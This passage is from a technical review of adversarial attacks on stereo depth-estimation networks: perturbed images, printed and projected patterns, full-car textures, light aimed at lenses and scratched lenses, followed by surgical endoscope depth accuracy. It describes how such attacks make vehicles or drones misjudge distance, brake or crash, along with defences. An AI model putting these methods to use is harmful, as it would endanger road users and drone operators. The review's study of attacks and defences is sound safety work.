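Changes computed in one step transferred to other networks better than those computed in repeated steps, probably because repeated steps fit the change too closely to one network. One-step changes computed for DeepPruner and AANet raised PSMNet's error to 55% and 54%. Wong and colleagues suggest that changes computed for AANet transfer best because they target two-dimensional convolutions, which all three networks contain. On the older KITTI 2012 images, however, changes computed for PSMNet generally transferred best, so this explanation is uncertain.

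### Why random noise did almost nothing

In this study, random noise barely changed the error of any of the three networks, but in DispBench it raised mean errors to about 100 pixels. At the largest limit, Wong and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, or 1.3 grey levels, which is less than the noise already in KITTI's noisiest images. DispBench's paper gives severity levels instead of standard deviations, but the Gaussian noise in RobustSpring is 23 times as strong as Wong and colleagues'. The two results are therefore compatible, as these networks tolerate faint noise but fail under heavy noise.

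A computed change is far more harmful than noise of equal strength because its effects add up. A pair of 256 by 640 colour images contains 983,040 brightness values. Suppose each has the same small influence on the error. If the computed change moves every value in its harmful direction, the total effect is 983,040 times that of one value. Noise moves the values in random directions, so most of the effects cancel and the typical total is only about 990 times that of one value, the square root of 983,040. The computed change would then be roughly a thousand times as effective. This is only a rough guide, because real pixels have unequal influence and networks are not linear.

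### A worst-case test and a realistic threat

To carry out this attack on a moving car, someone would need the network's weights, a good estimate of the true disparities, and the ability to alter both video streams before the network receives them. They would also need to compute the changes quickly. The iterated attack took about 30 seconds per image pair on a 2017 graphics card, during which a car at 80 km/h travels 660 m. The one-step attack took 0.87 seconds, and newer hardware would reduce both times. Wong and colleagues consider the attacks infeasible in practice and add that autonomous vehicles usually carry other range sensors, though a machine that relies on cameras alone would lack that protection.

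An attacker with this much access could simply replace the video with a recording of an empty road. The one advantage of the computed change is that a person watching the video would notice nothing wrong.

The main objection to the attack is that it changes each camera's image separately. A sticker or painted pattern looks almost the same to both cameras, so it cannot make one point brighter in the left image and darker in the right. *DepthVanish* (2025), a study of printed patterns, tested changes from Wong and colleagues' method and a later method as patches placed in driving scenes. The patches misled none of five networks, although one slightly affected PSMNet. According to the paper, neither method was meant for that use.

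These attacks are therefore more useful for testing the worst case than for modeling a likely crime. A successful attack proves that a harmful change exists within the limit, but does not show how often such a change would occur by accident. Random noise would have to shift most of a million pixel values in the right direction. A failed attack proves less, since a better search might have succeeded.

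### Changes that agree in both images

In 2022, Cheng, Wu and Healey, in *Revisiting Non-Parametric Matching Cost Volumes for Robust and Generalizable Stereo Matching*, answered the main objection with an attack that changes each point in the scene equally in both images. If *P* is the change to the right image and *D* is the true disparity, the altered images are

right′(x, y) = right(x, y) + P(x, y)

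left′(x, y) = left(x, y) + P(x − D(x, y), y).

The difference in brightness between correctly matched points stays exactly the same, and points that only one camera can see do not change. A network that matches points well should therefore still work, but the features it computes for matching points can become less alike, because the two views differ slightly to begin with and its layers can magnify those differences.

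*Towards Adversarially Robust and Domain Generalizable Stereo Matching* (Cheng, Healey and Wu, 2021), an earlier version of the work, gives results on the central part of 200 KITTI images. The table shows the percentage of pixels with an error above 3 pixels after 20 steps of PGD. "Trained on attacks" means the team fine-tuned the network on attacked images.

| Network | Original images | Consistent change, ε = 0.03 | Consistent change, ε = 0.06 | Separate changes, ε = 0.03 |
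|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 0.2 | 54.8 | 83.7 | 89.9 |
| GANet | 0.1 | 29.9 | 68.7 | 79.1 |
| LEAStereo | 0.4 | 29.1 | 63.6 | 64.3 |
| Cheng and colleagues' network | 0.3 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 11.3 |
| PSMNet, trained on attacks | 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Cheng and colleagues' network, trained on attacks | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The errors on the original images are so low partly because the networks had trained on many of those images. The attack is weaker when the two views must agree, but it is still very damaging. It would still be impractical, because someone would have to repaint every visible surface, changing its shade by a few grey levels, for a single position of the car.

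The team also confined the change to a patch of 40 by 40 pixels on a fairly flat surface in each of ten scenes. Over the whole image, the share of wrong pixels rose from 0.1% to 9.1% for GANet and from 0.2% to 4.5% for PSMNet. The patch covers less than 2% of even the cropped images, so the errors must have spread well beyond it. The team edited the images digitally, so the test did not include the effects of printing, lighting or a change of viewpoint.

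### Matching without learned features

Cheng and colleagues' own network matches the two images with the census transform rather than learned features. This older method records only whether each neighbour of a pixel is at least as bright as the pixel. The matching cost is the share of these comparisons whose results differ between the two images. The team computes it for windows from 3 to 11 pixels wide, and a trained network then aggregates the costs using learned features from the left image alone.

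A small change in brightness reverses few of these comparisons. In Cheng and colleagues' illustrative example, the central pixel has a value of 64 and its eight neighbours have values of 124, 74, 32, 124, 18, 157, 116 and 84. At ε = 0.03, an attack can move each value by 7.7 grey levels, so it can reverse a comparison only if the two values are within about 15 levels of each other. Only the neighbour at 74 is that close to the centre. If the change is consistent between views, any comparison reversed in one image is also reversed in the other, and the matching cost of the correct match does not change.

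To test whether the census transform was responsible, the team put learned features back into the same network. Its error under the consistent attack at ε = 0.03 rose from 3.8% to 15.2%. The network also did worse on unfamiliar scenes. After training only on Scene Flow, its KITTI error was 26.8% with learned features and 6.3% with the census transform. This fits the evidence from Chuah and colleagues that networks learn shortcuts from the colours of rendered images. On the KITTI leaderboard, where all the networks were fine-tuned, the census design was somewhat less accurate than LEAStereo, with an error of 2.4% compared with 1.7%.

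But the resistance to attack may be overstated. A yes-or-no comparison has no useful gradient, so an ordinary gradient attack fails even if harmful changes exist. To avoid this, Cheng and colleagues replaced the comparison with a smooth S-shaped curve, but they multiplied the brightness difference by 100,000 to keep the curve close to a sharp step. A difference of one grey level then becomes 392, where the curve's slope is so close to zero that a computer rounds it to zero. The attack therefore had a usable gradient only for neighbouring pixels of almost equal brightness, and a gentler curve might have led to a more damaging attack.

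### Driving the two sets of features apart

Wang, Hui and colleagues (2024), in *Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial Attack on Stereo Networks*, attacked the learned features directly. They shifted the right image's features by the disparities so that they lined up with the left image's. The attack then increased the disparity error together with

1 − (F_L · F_R) / (|F_L| × |F_R|),

which is 0 when the two feature vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge. Like Wong and colleagues, they changed each image separately.

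On KITTI, the iterated attack raised AANet's mean error to 164 pixels, compared with 48 when it targeted the disparity error alone. CREStereo, a newer network that refines its disparities from coarse to fine, was the least affected. One step of the attack raised its mean error only from 0.6 to 1.7 pixels, but repeated steps raised it to 84. Targeting features from early layers generally did more damage than targeting later ones, which supports Cheng and colleagues' view that the weakness is in the matching.

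They also computed changes using ResNet-18, a common image classifier, instead of a stereo network. These changes raised D1 from about 1.1% to 6.7% for AANet and from 2.9% to 5.2% for CREStereo. The mean errors stayed at about one pixel or less, so this attack is much weaker, but it requires no knowledge of the target network.

An attack that maximises the average disparity error will tend to make objects appear closer than they are. A car 50 m away has a disparity of 7.8 pixels in KITTI's geometry, so an attack can lower it by at most 7.8 pixels but raise it by more than 180. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the iterated attack moved the most common disparity to about 180 pixels, which KITTI's geometry would convert to a distance of 2.2 m. A vehicle would then brake for obstacles that do not exist. Making a distant car appear further away is more dangerous, but needs an error of only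 a few pixels, which adds little to the average. The published error rates are therefore poor evidence of whether an attack could cause this mistake.

### Training on attacked images

Blurring the images to remove the changes made the errors worse, so Wong and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on a mixture of original and attacked images, a method called adversarial training. PSMNet's error under the original one-step attack at ε = 0.02 fell from 97.3% to 2.7%. When they computed a new attack for the retrained network, its error was 13.8%. They tested this defence only against one-step attacks, although iterated attacks are stronger.

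Training on the smallest changes (ε = 0.002) gave less protection but left accuracy on the original images essentially unchanged. Training on the largest changes raised the error on those images by about 0.4 percentage points. Wong and colleagues conclude that stereo networks, unlike image classifiers, can gain robustness without losing accuracy, because correct matching does not depend on what the network has learned.

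Cheng and colleagues report that accuracy on the original images drops significantly, but their figures are closer to Wong and colleagues' than this suggests. For PSMNet, the share of errors above 3 pixels rose by 0.5 percentage points, while the share above 1 pixel rose from 2% to 8%. Most of the lost precision is too small to affect D1, though it matters at long range. Some of the loss may also be detail the network had memorised, because the test included its training images.

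The protection from adversarial training did not extend to patches. In the ten patch scenes, adversarially trained PSMNet had an error of 8.6%, compared with 4.5% for the ordinary version, and GANet and LEAStereo also did worse after the training. Ten scenes are too few for a precise comparison, but a manufacturer could not assume that training against one kind of attack protects against another.

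### Newer networks

Attacks designed to work in many scenes transfer poorly between networks. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) optimised patches of 150 by 300 pixels over KITTI's training images, keeping the two views consistent, and tested them on other KITTI images. They computed patches for each of nine networks and tried them on the other eight, giving 72 combinations. Transfer was poor in 61 of the 72 when the attack targeted the features, in 66 when it targeted the initial cost volume, and in all 72 when it targeted either of the later stages. An attacker using this method would usually fail without the target network's weights.

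One of the nine was MonSter, which uses a single-image depth model, but Liu and colleagues tested the version fine-tuned on KITTI. There appears to be no published gradient attack on a foundation stereo model used without fine-tuning, so we don't know how well FoundationStereo and its faster successors would resist one. Their varied training data may help, but FoundationStereo takes features from Depth Anything V2, which anyone can download, and an attacker could compute changes on that model much as Wang and colleagues did on ResNet-18. Fast-FoundationStereo was trained to reproduce FoundationStereo's features, so the same changes might mislead both.

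## Physical patterns and light that mislead stereo cameras

The attacks in the previous section change the images after the cameras have taken them. Objects and lights in the scene can also cause large errors, and an attacker who uses them needs no access to the vehicle's computer. The simplest case is a repeating pattern, which both cameras record correctly but which matches itself at several disparities.

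### Why stripes have several matches

Suppose vertical stripes repeat every 6 pixels in both images, and the surface has a true disparity of 12 pixels. At 12 pixels, each stripe in the left image lines up with the same stripe in the right image. At 6 or 18 pixels, each stripe lines up with a neighbouring one, and the match looks just as good. *DepthVanish* gives the general rule for the matching cost *C* at a pixel *x*:

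C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns), for every whole number n,

where *s* is the distance between repetitions in pixels. With KITTI's cameras, a disparity of 12 pixels corresponds to 32 m, 6 pixels to 65 m and 18 pixels to 22 m.

The spacing of the stripes on the real object determines how wrong the distance can be. Stripes a distance *w* apart on a surface *Z* metres away are *fw*/*Z* pixels apart in the image. Adding *n* of these spacings to the true disparity gives

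false distance = Z × B / (B + nw).

The stripes in the example are 27 cm apart, half of KITTI's baseline. Matching each stripe to its neighbour therefore either doubles the estimated distance or reduces it by a third, however far away the surface is.

The car from the first section travels at 80 km/h and starts to brake at a measured distance of 45 m. If a stationary lorry with these stripes appears twice as far away as it is, the car starts to brake 22.5 m from the lorry and hits it at about 54 km/h. If the lorry appears a third nearer than it is, the car brakes early and stops 26 m short of it.

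A short baseline makes the second kind of error more likely. If a fence 5 m away has railings 15 cm apart, the nearest false matches with KITTI's cameras put it at 3.9 m and 6.9 m. With the mobile robot's 12 cm baseline, the nearest false match in one direction puts the fence at 2.2 m, but a match in the other direction would need a negative disparity, which no real point can have. When the railings are further apart than the cameras, every false match makes the fence appear too near.

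Smoothness penalties like those in semi-global matching do little to resolve the ambiguity, because a flat surface shifted by one whole stripe is still flat. Comparing the left and right disparity maps may not help either, since both can contain the same one-stripe error. The best evidence is at the edges of the pattern, where a wrong shift leaves a stripe without a match, so a matcher has to carry information from the edges across the whole surface.

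If every stripe on a surface 32 m away matches equally well, a network that averages over all candidate disparities from 0 to 191 pixels would place the surface about 4 m away. It would make a similar error with a uniform sky.

### A pattern projected onto a car

A study due to be presented at ACM CCS, a computer security conference, in November 2026 tested this weakness on a real vehicle. Researchers at the University of Florida and two Japanese universities projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, according to the Florida announcement, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). An autonomous vehicle's perception system then placed part of the car nearer than it was. The error was enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking, but the announcement does not make clear whether a vehicle braked.

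The team tested several sensors, hand-designed algorithms and neural networks, and found the same weakness in all of them. A small pattern in the right place could make an obstacle appear nearer or further away than it was, depending on the pattern. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, stresses that a striped fence or a row of evenly spaced objects can have the same effect without any attacker. A manufacturer therefore has reason to test for this error even if it considers an attack unlikely.

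Rampazzi's team developed two defences against the ambiguity. For hand-designed algorithms, they changed the software to recognise a repeating pattern and stop the system from selecting a wrong match. They also modified the neural networks to respond differently to such patterns. The team tested this approach in simulation and with a real vehicle and sensors at the university's test site. The announcement contains no error rates or confidence values, and no measured results for the defences, so it establishes that the weakness is widespread but not how often it causes a failure or how much the defences help.

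### Printed patches

In *DepthVanish*, RAFT-Stereo estimated a distance of 7.1 m for a patch of plain repeated texture 7 m away, but 14.1 m when there were regular gaps between the repetitions. The paper attributes the larger error to the gaps making the competing matches more ambiguous. The effect was weaker at close range, where a mistake matters most. The team therefore used the network's gradients to optimise the texture and the gaps together, aiming for zero disparity, which would make the patch appear infinitely far away.

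They placed the resulting patches digitally in 40 KITTI image pairs and counted a pixel as wrong only if it also appeared several times too far away. By this measure, 55% of the patch was wrong for PSMNet, 92% for the transformer STTR and 97% for DeepPruner. STTR's mean error was 69 pixels. A patch 5 m from KITTI's cameras has a disparity of 78 pixels, so a 69-pixel error could reduce the disparity to less than 9 pixels and make the patch appear more than 43 m away.

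The team also printed the patches and photographed them with a phone, moving it 30 cm sideways between the left and right pictures. The networks again placed the patches too far away, but by less than in the edited images, which the team attributes to lighting and imprecise photography. Intel's RealSense D435i, a commercial stereo camera, also gave wrong depths, including when the patch was angled. The RealSense results are depth images without error figures, so they don't show how large the errors were.

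Liu and colleagues' gradient-based patches transferred poorly between networks. Their second method, PatchHunter, does not use gradients. It searches about 44,000 combinations of nine visual properties, such as shape, colour and texture. A program proposes a combination, measures the error it causes, and learns from the result which to try next. Attackers need only the target network's outputs, or those of a different network if they cannot access the target.

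On KITTI, the patterns this search found for each of the nine networks caused D1 errors over 62% to 90% of the patch area. When the team tested each pattern on the other eight networks, the error still exceeded 50% in 60% of the pairings, compared with 3% for the best gradient method. The successful patterns shared repeated blocks, holes and sharp edges. Repetition confuses the matching, and holes break the assumption that neighbouring pixels have similar disparities. Three hand-designed algorithms, including semi-global matching, also failed on a patch found for a neural network.

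The simulator tests used CARLA, a program that renders realistic driving scenes. As a simulated vehicle approached each network's own pattern from 10 m to 2 m, the network's estimates were wrong over an average of 41% to 76% of the patch. The team then mounted stereo cameras with a 30 cm baseline on an unmanned ground vehicle and drove it towards two printed patches. The table gives D1 inside each patch for the networks Mocha and MonSter.

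| Distance to the patches | PatchHunter's pattern | Gradient-computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 m | 22% | 8% |
| 6–8 m | 37% | 4% |
| 4–6 m | 67% | 7% |
| 2–4 m | 91% | 44% |

The pattern's effect was greatest in normal daylight, at 70%, and fell to about 40% in deep shadow or direct noon sun. Liu and colleagues had no laser scanner to measure the true depth, so they coloured in the patches on the recorded images and used the network's own output for those areas as the reference. A plain coloured area has little texture to match, so the reference depended on the network inferring its depth correctly from the edges.

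The tests also went no further than 10 m. A car that decelerates at 6 m/s² can stop within that distance only from speeds below about 39 km/h. The results are therefore more relevant to delivery robots and parking than to fast roads, where a car would have to start braking much earlier.

Retraining gave partial protection. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned PSMNet, RAFT-Stereo and Mocha on images that contained many patches with the three common features. The error on the old patterns fell from over 70% to 2%, 1% and 5%. The team then repeated the search against the retrained networks, as an attacker who knew about the defence would, and found new patterns with errors of 34%, 31% and 29%. Adversarial training on gradient-computed patches did not stop PatchHunter either. The team suggests adding a laser scanner as a separate reference, but did not test this.

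### A texture that covers a whole car

A patch covers only part of an object and works best from the front. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, covered a whole car with a texture. They rendered the car from each camera's position so that the two views were consistent, and used the network's gradients to adjust the texture until the car's estimated depth matched the background. They set separate target depths for the upper and lower parts of the car, because the road behind the bottom is nearer than the scene behind the roof.

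They tested five networks, including PSMNet and RAFT-Stereo, in CARLA with the car at different distances and angles. With ordinary paint, between 57% and 79% of the car's pixels had an estimated depth clearly different from the background's. With the computed texture, only 6% to 8% did. For RAFT-Stereo, this share fell by 70 percentage points, although the texture reportedly altered the depth at only 57% of the car's pixels. Both figures can be correct only if the estimated depth of the background also changed, or if the figures come from different sets of images.

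Zhao and colleagues then connected the depth estimates to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and measured how often the simulated vehicle hit the car in front. It never hit the car when that car had ordinary paint or a random pattern, but it crashed in 62% to 76% of runs when the car had the computed texture. In one scene, the vehicle changed lanes safely behind the ordinary car but kept its speed and lane behind the altered one. The team selected representative scenes, so these rates do not predict how often crashes would occur in traffic.

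The attacker normally needs access to the target network, but a texture computed for PSMNet also worked on other networks. With that texture, about 13% of the car stood out from the background in RAFT-Stereo's output, compared with 8% with a texture computed for RAFT-Stereo.

The physical test used a 1:30 3D-printed car and two phones, which took 300 image pairs. In every condition the team tabulated, less than 10% of the altered model stood out from its background, compared with 40% to 56% of the ordinary one. At 1:30 scale, KITTI's baseline, the distance between its two cameras, would shrink to 1.8 cm. Two phones are hard to place that close together, so the camera geometry probably differed from that on a real car. The paper's main text includes no test of a defence.

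### Light aimed at the lenses

A bright light can make a stereo system detect an obstacle in empty air. In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2022) aimed two light sources at a pair of stereo cameras. Strong light reflects inside a lens and leaves bright spots, known as lens flare, in different places in the two images. If the matcher pairs two spots that do not come from the same point, the depth formula still gives a distance. On the mobile robot, a false pair 28 pixels apart would appear as an obstacle 3 m away.

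The attack produced false depths on two commercial stereo cameras, at up to 15 m at night and 8 m in daylight. Liu and colleagues object that it works reliably only in low light and that someone has to operate the lights during the attack. Zhou's team also tried it on a commercial drone in flight and could repeatedly make the drone stop suddenly or drift far off course, even though its software combined data from several sensors. Sensor fusion, at least in the form this drone used, is therefore a weaker safeguard than it may appear.

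Michigan State University (2022) describes the defences as straightforward: hoods over the lenses to block some of the light, and changes to the obstacle-avoidance software. The paper's abstract, however, describes its countermeasures only as potential. A hood cannot block a lamp within the camera's view. Protection would then depend on the software, and an attacker who knew how it rejected false obstacles could adjust the lights to get past it.

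Guo and Tan's *Rolling in the Deep* describes a related attack on drones that exploits the way many cameras record the rows of an image one after another. The attack adds faint, structured changes to both stereo images.

### A scratch on one lens

Damage to a single camera can have a similar effect with no attacker present at the time. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied small scratches that spread light from headlights or sunlit metal into a bright streak across the image. Most of their tests used networks that estimate depth from one camera, but they also covered one side of a RealSense stereo camera with scratched glass and left the other clean. Where the streak appeared, the camera reported a continuous surface about 2 m away, but the true distance was 21 m.

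On the mobile robot, these distances correspond to 42 and 4 pixels, so such an error would be far larger than one from a slight misalignment. The second camera did not prevent the error, because stereo matching cannot determine which image is damaged. However, this was a single before-and-after comparison in one scene, so it does not show how often a scratch would cause such an error.

Ordinary wear is probably less harmful than a deliberate scratch. In the single-camera tests, randomly placed scratches always shifted the depth estimate less than scratches computed to mislead the network. The effect depends on a bright, compact light. When a target vehicle's lights were off, the same scratched cover changed the average distance estimate by less than 2%. An inspection under even lighting could therefore miss a scratch that causes large errors when a car approaches with its headlights on.

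He and colleagues tested defences only on a single-camera network. At night, a scratch on the lens could increase the estimated distance of a vehicle by 23%. Two programs that remove lens flare reduced this error to 21.5% and 19.6%, but they raised the processing time from 15 milliseconds per image to about 170 and 50, and one of them erased real headlights. Increasing the contrast strengthened another version of the attack. The team then trained the network on scratched images and computed new scratches for the retrained network. These still increased the estimated distance by 20% or reduced it by 33%, almost as much as before. They conclude that a defence probably has to inspect the lens itself.

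### From a wrong depth map to a wrong manoeuvre

The studies differ most in whether they measured what a vehicle did or only what its depth map contained.

| Study | What the team tested | Did the attacker know the matching method? | What changed | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Florida | Simulation, real vehicle and sensors | Not stated; several methods shared the weakness | Depth, by enough to trigger braking | Changes to algorithms and networks; no published figures yet |
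| Zhou and colleagues | Two stereo cameras, simulated drone, commercial drone in flight | Relied on general weaknesses of stereo matching and lenses | Drone stopped or drifted | Lens hoods and software changes, as proposals |
| *DepthVanish* | Recorded images, phone photographs, RealSense camera | Yes for the network used to compute the patch; no for the RealSense | Depth map only | None in the main text |
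| Liu and colleagues | Recorded images, simulator, cameras on a moving ground vehicle | No | Depth map only | Retraining; partly effective against an attacker who searched again |
| Zhao and colleagues | Simulator with driving software, photographs of a model car | Yes, in the main tests | Collisions in simulation | None in the main text |
| He and colleagues | One RealSense scene with a scratched cover | Not stated for the stereo test | Depth map only | Retraining on a single-camera network; failed against new scratches |

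A small patch can cause false braking, but hiding a car requires depth errors over most of its surface. If a patch makes the middle of a car appear 40 m too far away, the rest of the car still appears at the right distance, and the planner should still detect an obstacle. If the patch makes the same area appear too near, that area alone can look like an obstacle and cause the vehicle to brake.

The simulated collisions fit this account. When Zhao and colleagues put two earlier kinds of patch on the car, including one by Cheng and colleagues, the vehicle behind crashed in 4% to 17% of runs, compared with at least 62% for the texture that covered the whole car. The error rate inside a patch, which *DepthVanish* and Liu and colleagues measured, is a poor predictor of collisions unless the patch covers most of the obstacle.

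## Stereo depth inside the body

Stereo networks face some of the same difficulties in surgery as on the road, including glare, haze and hidden surfaces, but the tissue is only centimetres away and the cameras are millimetres apart. *iMED* (Bonilla, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a baseline of 4 mm for the endoscopes of a current da Vinci robot. At that baseline, a one-pixel error changes the estimated depth by roughly a millimetre. Errors of this size matter in surgery, but few measurements of true depth are accurate enough to detect them.

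### How a surgical scene disturbs matching

In a survey of depth estimation for endoscopes, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2025) list low texture, low contrast, reflections and uneven lighting among the main obstacles. These and other surgical conditions affect different stages of matching.

At short working distances, disparities can exceed the range that a network searches. With the illustrative endoscope from the first section (a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a baseline of 4.5 mm), tissue 20 mm away has a disparity of 225 pixels, beyond the limit of 192 in many networks. In *MSDESIS*, Psychogyios, Mazomenos and colleagues (2022) set the limit of their surgical network to 320 pixels, which would allow this endoscope to measure tissue as close as 14 mm.

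Wet tissue reflects the endoscope's lamp as bright spots. A spot hides the texture that the feature stage uses, and it creates a false match because it falls on a slightly different point on the tissue in each image. If the surface is flat and faces the camera, the lamp's reflection appears as far behind the surface as the lamp is in front of it, so tissue 80 mm away gives a sharp match at 160 mm. On a bulging organ with a radius of curvature of 20 mm, the spot appears about 9 mm behind the surface. Both errors make the tissue look further away than it is, which is dangerous because an approaching instrument could reach it sooner than expected.

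The lamp sits at the tip of the endoscope, so tissue at 40 mm receives about four times as much light as tissue at 80 mm. Near tissue may be overexposed while distant tissue is too dark to distinguish from sensor noise, and both effects make features less distinctive. The lamp also moves with the camera, which changes the shading from one video frame to the next. This has little effect on matching within a stereo pair, since both images share the same light, but it makes methods that compare successive frames less reliable.

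Smoke from instruments that cut by burning lowers contrast, much as fog does, and makes the matching scores of different disparities more alike. Blood covers textured tissue with a uniform, glossy layer, so the aggregation stage must fill in depth from the surroundings. Instruments also hide tissue from one of the two lenses. If an instrument is 60 mm away and the tissue behind it is 80 mm away, the right camera cannot see a strip of it about 1.5 mm wide along the instrument's left edge.

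Breathing and heartbeat disturb matching only if the two cameras take their pictures at different times. If one camera is 10 milliseconds late and the tissue moves sideways at 50 mm per second, the tissue moves 0.5 mm between the two pictures. That is 11% of the baseline, so the disparity is also wrong by 11%, and tissue at 80 mm appears at either 72 mm or 90 mm, depending on the direction of movement. The same delay and movement would have almost no effect on cameras half a metre apart. Psychogyios and colleagues found imperfect timing between the left and right images in RIS2017, a set of recordings of operations on pigs.

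### Where the reference depth comes from

Nobody can scan the inside of a patient with a laser during surgery, so most reference depths come from dead animals. SCARED used projected light patterns to measure the shape of tissue in pig cadavers from the camera's position. This gives a direct reference for a small number of still images. For the video frames between them, the reference depends on the scan and the robot's recorded movements.

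Besides the calibration errors in two of SCARED's seven training sets, Psychogyios and colleagues report that some reference points lie behind the camera and that the videos' reference data is not perfectly synchronized with the images. They removed the obvious outliers and kept only 25 still images, 17 for training and 8 for checking progress.

The accuracy of SERV-CT's reference depends on how precisely each CT scan was aligned with the endoscope's images. The Hamlyn collection is much larger and includes living tissue. *EndoGMDE* (2025), a paper on a network that estimates depth from one image, tests the network on 92,672 Hamlyn frames. But according to Bonilla and colleagues, only two Hamlyn sequences have CT scans, and both show artificial organs.

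| Dataset | Tissue | Size | Reference depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCARED | Pig cadavers | 7 training and 2 test sets, with 5,909 test pairs | Projected light patterns; calculated for video frames |
| SERV-CT | Two pig cadavers | 16 pairs | CT scan |
| Hamlyn | Artificial organs, removed organs and living tissue | 92,672 frames in 21 rectified videos | CT scan for two sequences |
| RIS2017 | Pigs during operations | 3,000 pairs | None |
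| StereoMIS | Living tissue | 16 sequences | None |
| iMED | Animal organs, three human cadavers and one live pig | 340 sequences | Output of a stereo model |

An error in the reference limits the accuracy that anyone can claim for a network. If the two errors are independent,

measured error = √(network error² + reference error²),

where each error is the root mean square (RMS), which gives large errors extra weight. With a reference error of 1 mm, a network whose true error is 0.5 mm scores 1.12 mm, and one whose true error is 0.2 mm scores 1.02 mm. The second network is two and a half times as accurate, but the scores hardly differ.

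Reference depths can easily be wrong by a millimetre or more. If the endoscope moves towards the tissue at 20 mm per second and the reference is 80 milliseconds late, every depth is off by 1.6 mm. In iMED, small laser-etched markers are used to find the relative position of two endoscopes. At a distance of 5 cm, the error is 0.6 mm in the live pig, 0.8 mm in cadavers and 1.9 mm in separate organs.

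### Errors in millimetres

Early networks needed some training on surgical data. Psychogyios and colleagues built two versions of MSDESIS, one with a small feature stage and one with a large one. Their mean errors were similar on rendered images from FlyingThings3D, at 1.3 and 1.4 pixels, but on SCARED's test videos the small version had an average error of 8.9 mm and the large one 25.6 mm.

Fine-tuning on the 17 still images reduced the small version's error to 2.85 mm. The error also fell, to 3.41 mm, when the team trained the network only to outline instruments in single surgical images, without any depth data. Depth estimation and outlining use the same feature stage, so learning to recognise instruments seems to have adapted the features to surgical images in general. Outlines are much easier to obtain than true depths, so this is a practical way to prepare a network for surgery.

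In *Camera Augmentation*, Sharifian, Rabbani and colleagues tested general-purpose networks with no surgical training on SCARED's still images. The table shows these results alongside those on the test videos.

| Network | Surgical training | SCARED images | Mean depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSDESIS, small version | None | Test videos | 8.91 mm |
| MSDESIS, small version | Instrument outlines only | Test videos | 3.41 mm |
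| MSDESIS, small version | 17 images with depth | Test videos | 2.85 mm |
| RAFT-Stereo | Fine-tuned | Test videos | 2.65 mm |
| StereoMamba | 25 pairs with depth | Test videos | 2.55 mm |
| DeepPruner | SCARED challenge entry | Test videos | 2.33 mm |
| MSDESIS | Yes | Still images | 1.39 mm |
| RAFT-Stereo | None | Still images | 1.01 mm |
| FoundationStereo | None | Still images | 0.97 mm |

After surgical fine-tuning, RAFT-Stereo had an error of 2.65 mm on the videos, compared with 1.01 mm on the still images without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have increased the error that much. Because only the still images have a directly measured reference, errors in the video reference probably explain much of the gap, although the videos also contain movement and partly different anatomy. Small differences in rank are therefore hard to interpret. *StereoMamba* describes its 2.55 mm as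 state of the art, but the DeepPruner entry's error is 0.2 mm lower, a difference that may be smaller than the error in the reference.

RAFT-Stereo and FoundationStereo perform almost equally on the still images, but on ETH3D FoundationStereo makes about a fifth as many errors as RAFT-Stereo. Either these surgical images are easy for both networks or the reference is too inaccurate to show a difference between them. MSDESIS did worse than both, even though the test may have included images it was trained on.

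Individual errors can also be larger when the mean error is below 1 mm. FoundationStereo's RMS error was 2.3 mm, and 5% of its disparities were wrong by more than 3 pixels. In the illustrative endoscope, a 3-pixel error changes the estimated depth of tissue at 80 mm by at least 4 mm. On the test videos, 27% of StereoMamba's disparities were wrong by more than 3 pixels.

These results all come from cadavers, which do not bleed or pulse. StereoMamba was also assessed on operations in living animals, for which no true depth measurements exist. Its developers shifted the left image by the predicted disparities and measured how closely the result matched the real right image. This comparison is least informative where depth is hardest to estimate. On evenly coloured tissue, a disparity that is wrong by 5 pixels gives almost the same colour as the correct one. On a bright reflection, even the correct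 disparity gives a poor match, because the reflection appears on a different part of the tissue in the other view.

StereoMamba averaged a signal-to-noise ratio of 16.1 decibels on one of the similarity measures, which corresponds to a typical brightness difference of about 40 out of 255 grey levels. Small disparity errors are unlikely to cause such a large difference on smooth tissue. Hidden areas or a brightness difference between the cameras probably contribute, so the measure is a poor substitute for an error in millimetres.

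### Correcting the disparities afterwards

In *A disparity refinement framework for learning-based stereo matching methods in cross-domain setting*, Yang, Simon and Linte (2023) took four networks trained only on Scene Flow and ran them on SERV-CT. The errors were concentrated in reflections, hidden areas and tissue with little texture, where the disparity maps had spikes, streaks and holes. The framework corrected the maps with hand-designed rules and left the networks unchanged.

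The correction begins by calculating two scores for each pixel:

smoothness = 1 − 20 × |d − m| / m

brightness match = 1 − 2 × |I_L − I_R| / I_L.

Here *d* is the pixel's disparity, *m* is the mean disparity in a small window around it, and I_L and I_R are the brightnesses of the two matched pixels. The program multiplies the scores to get a confidence value, which it sets to zero in bright reflections and where the matching point would lie outside the right image. If the confidence is below 0.5, the program replaces the pixel's disparity with the median disparity of trusted pixels found in eight directions. At a disparity of 56 pixels, a deviation of 1.4 pixels from the neighbours is enough for the program to reject the value.

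A second step adjusts the whole disparity map at once to make it smooth and to align the pattern of brightness changes around each pixel in the two images. This pattern stays the same if one image is uniformly brighter, which helps when the two cameras record the tissue differently. The table gives the RMS depth error in millimetres before and after both steps.

| Network | All pixels, before | All pixels, after | Visible to both cameras, before | Visible to both cameras, after |
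|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 25.2 | 7.9 | 23.0 | 6.5 |
| AANet | 13.3 | 4.9 | 11.9 | 3.5 |
| LEAStereo | 12.2 | 4.5 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| STTR | 27.1 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 3.4 |

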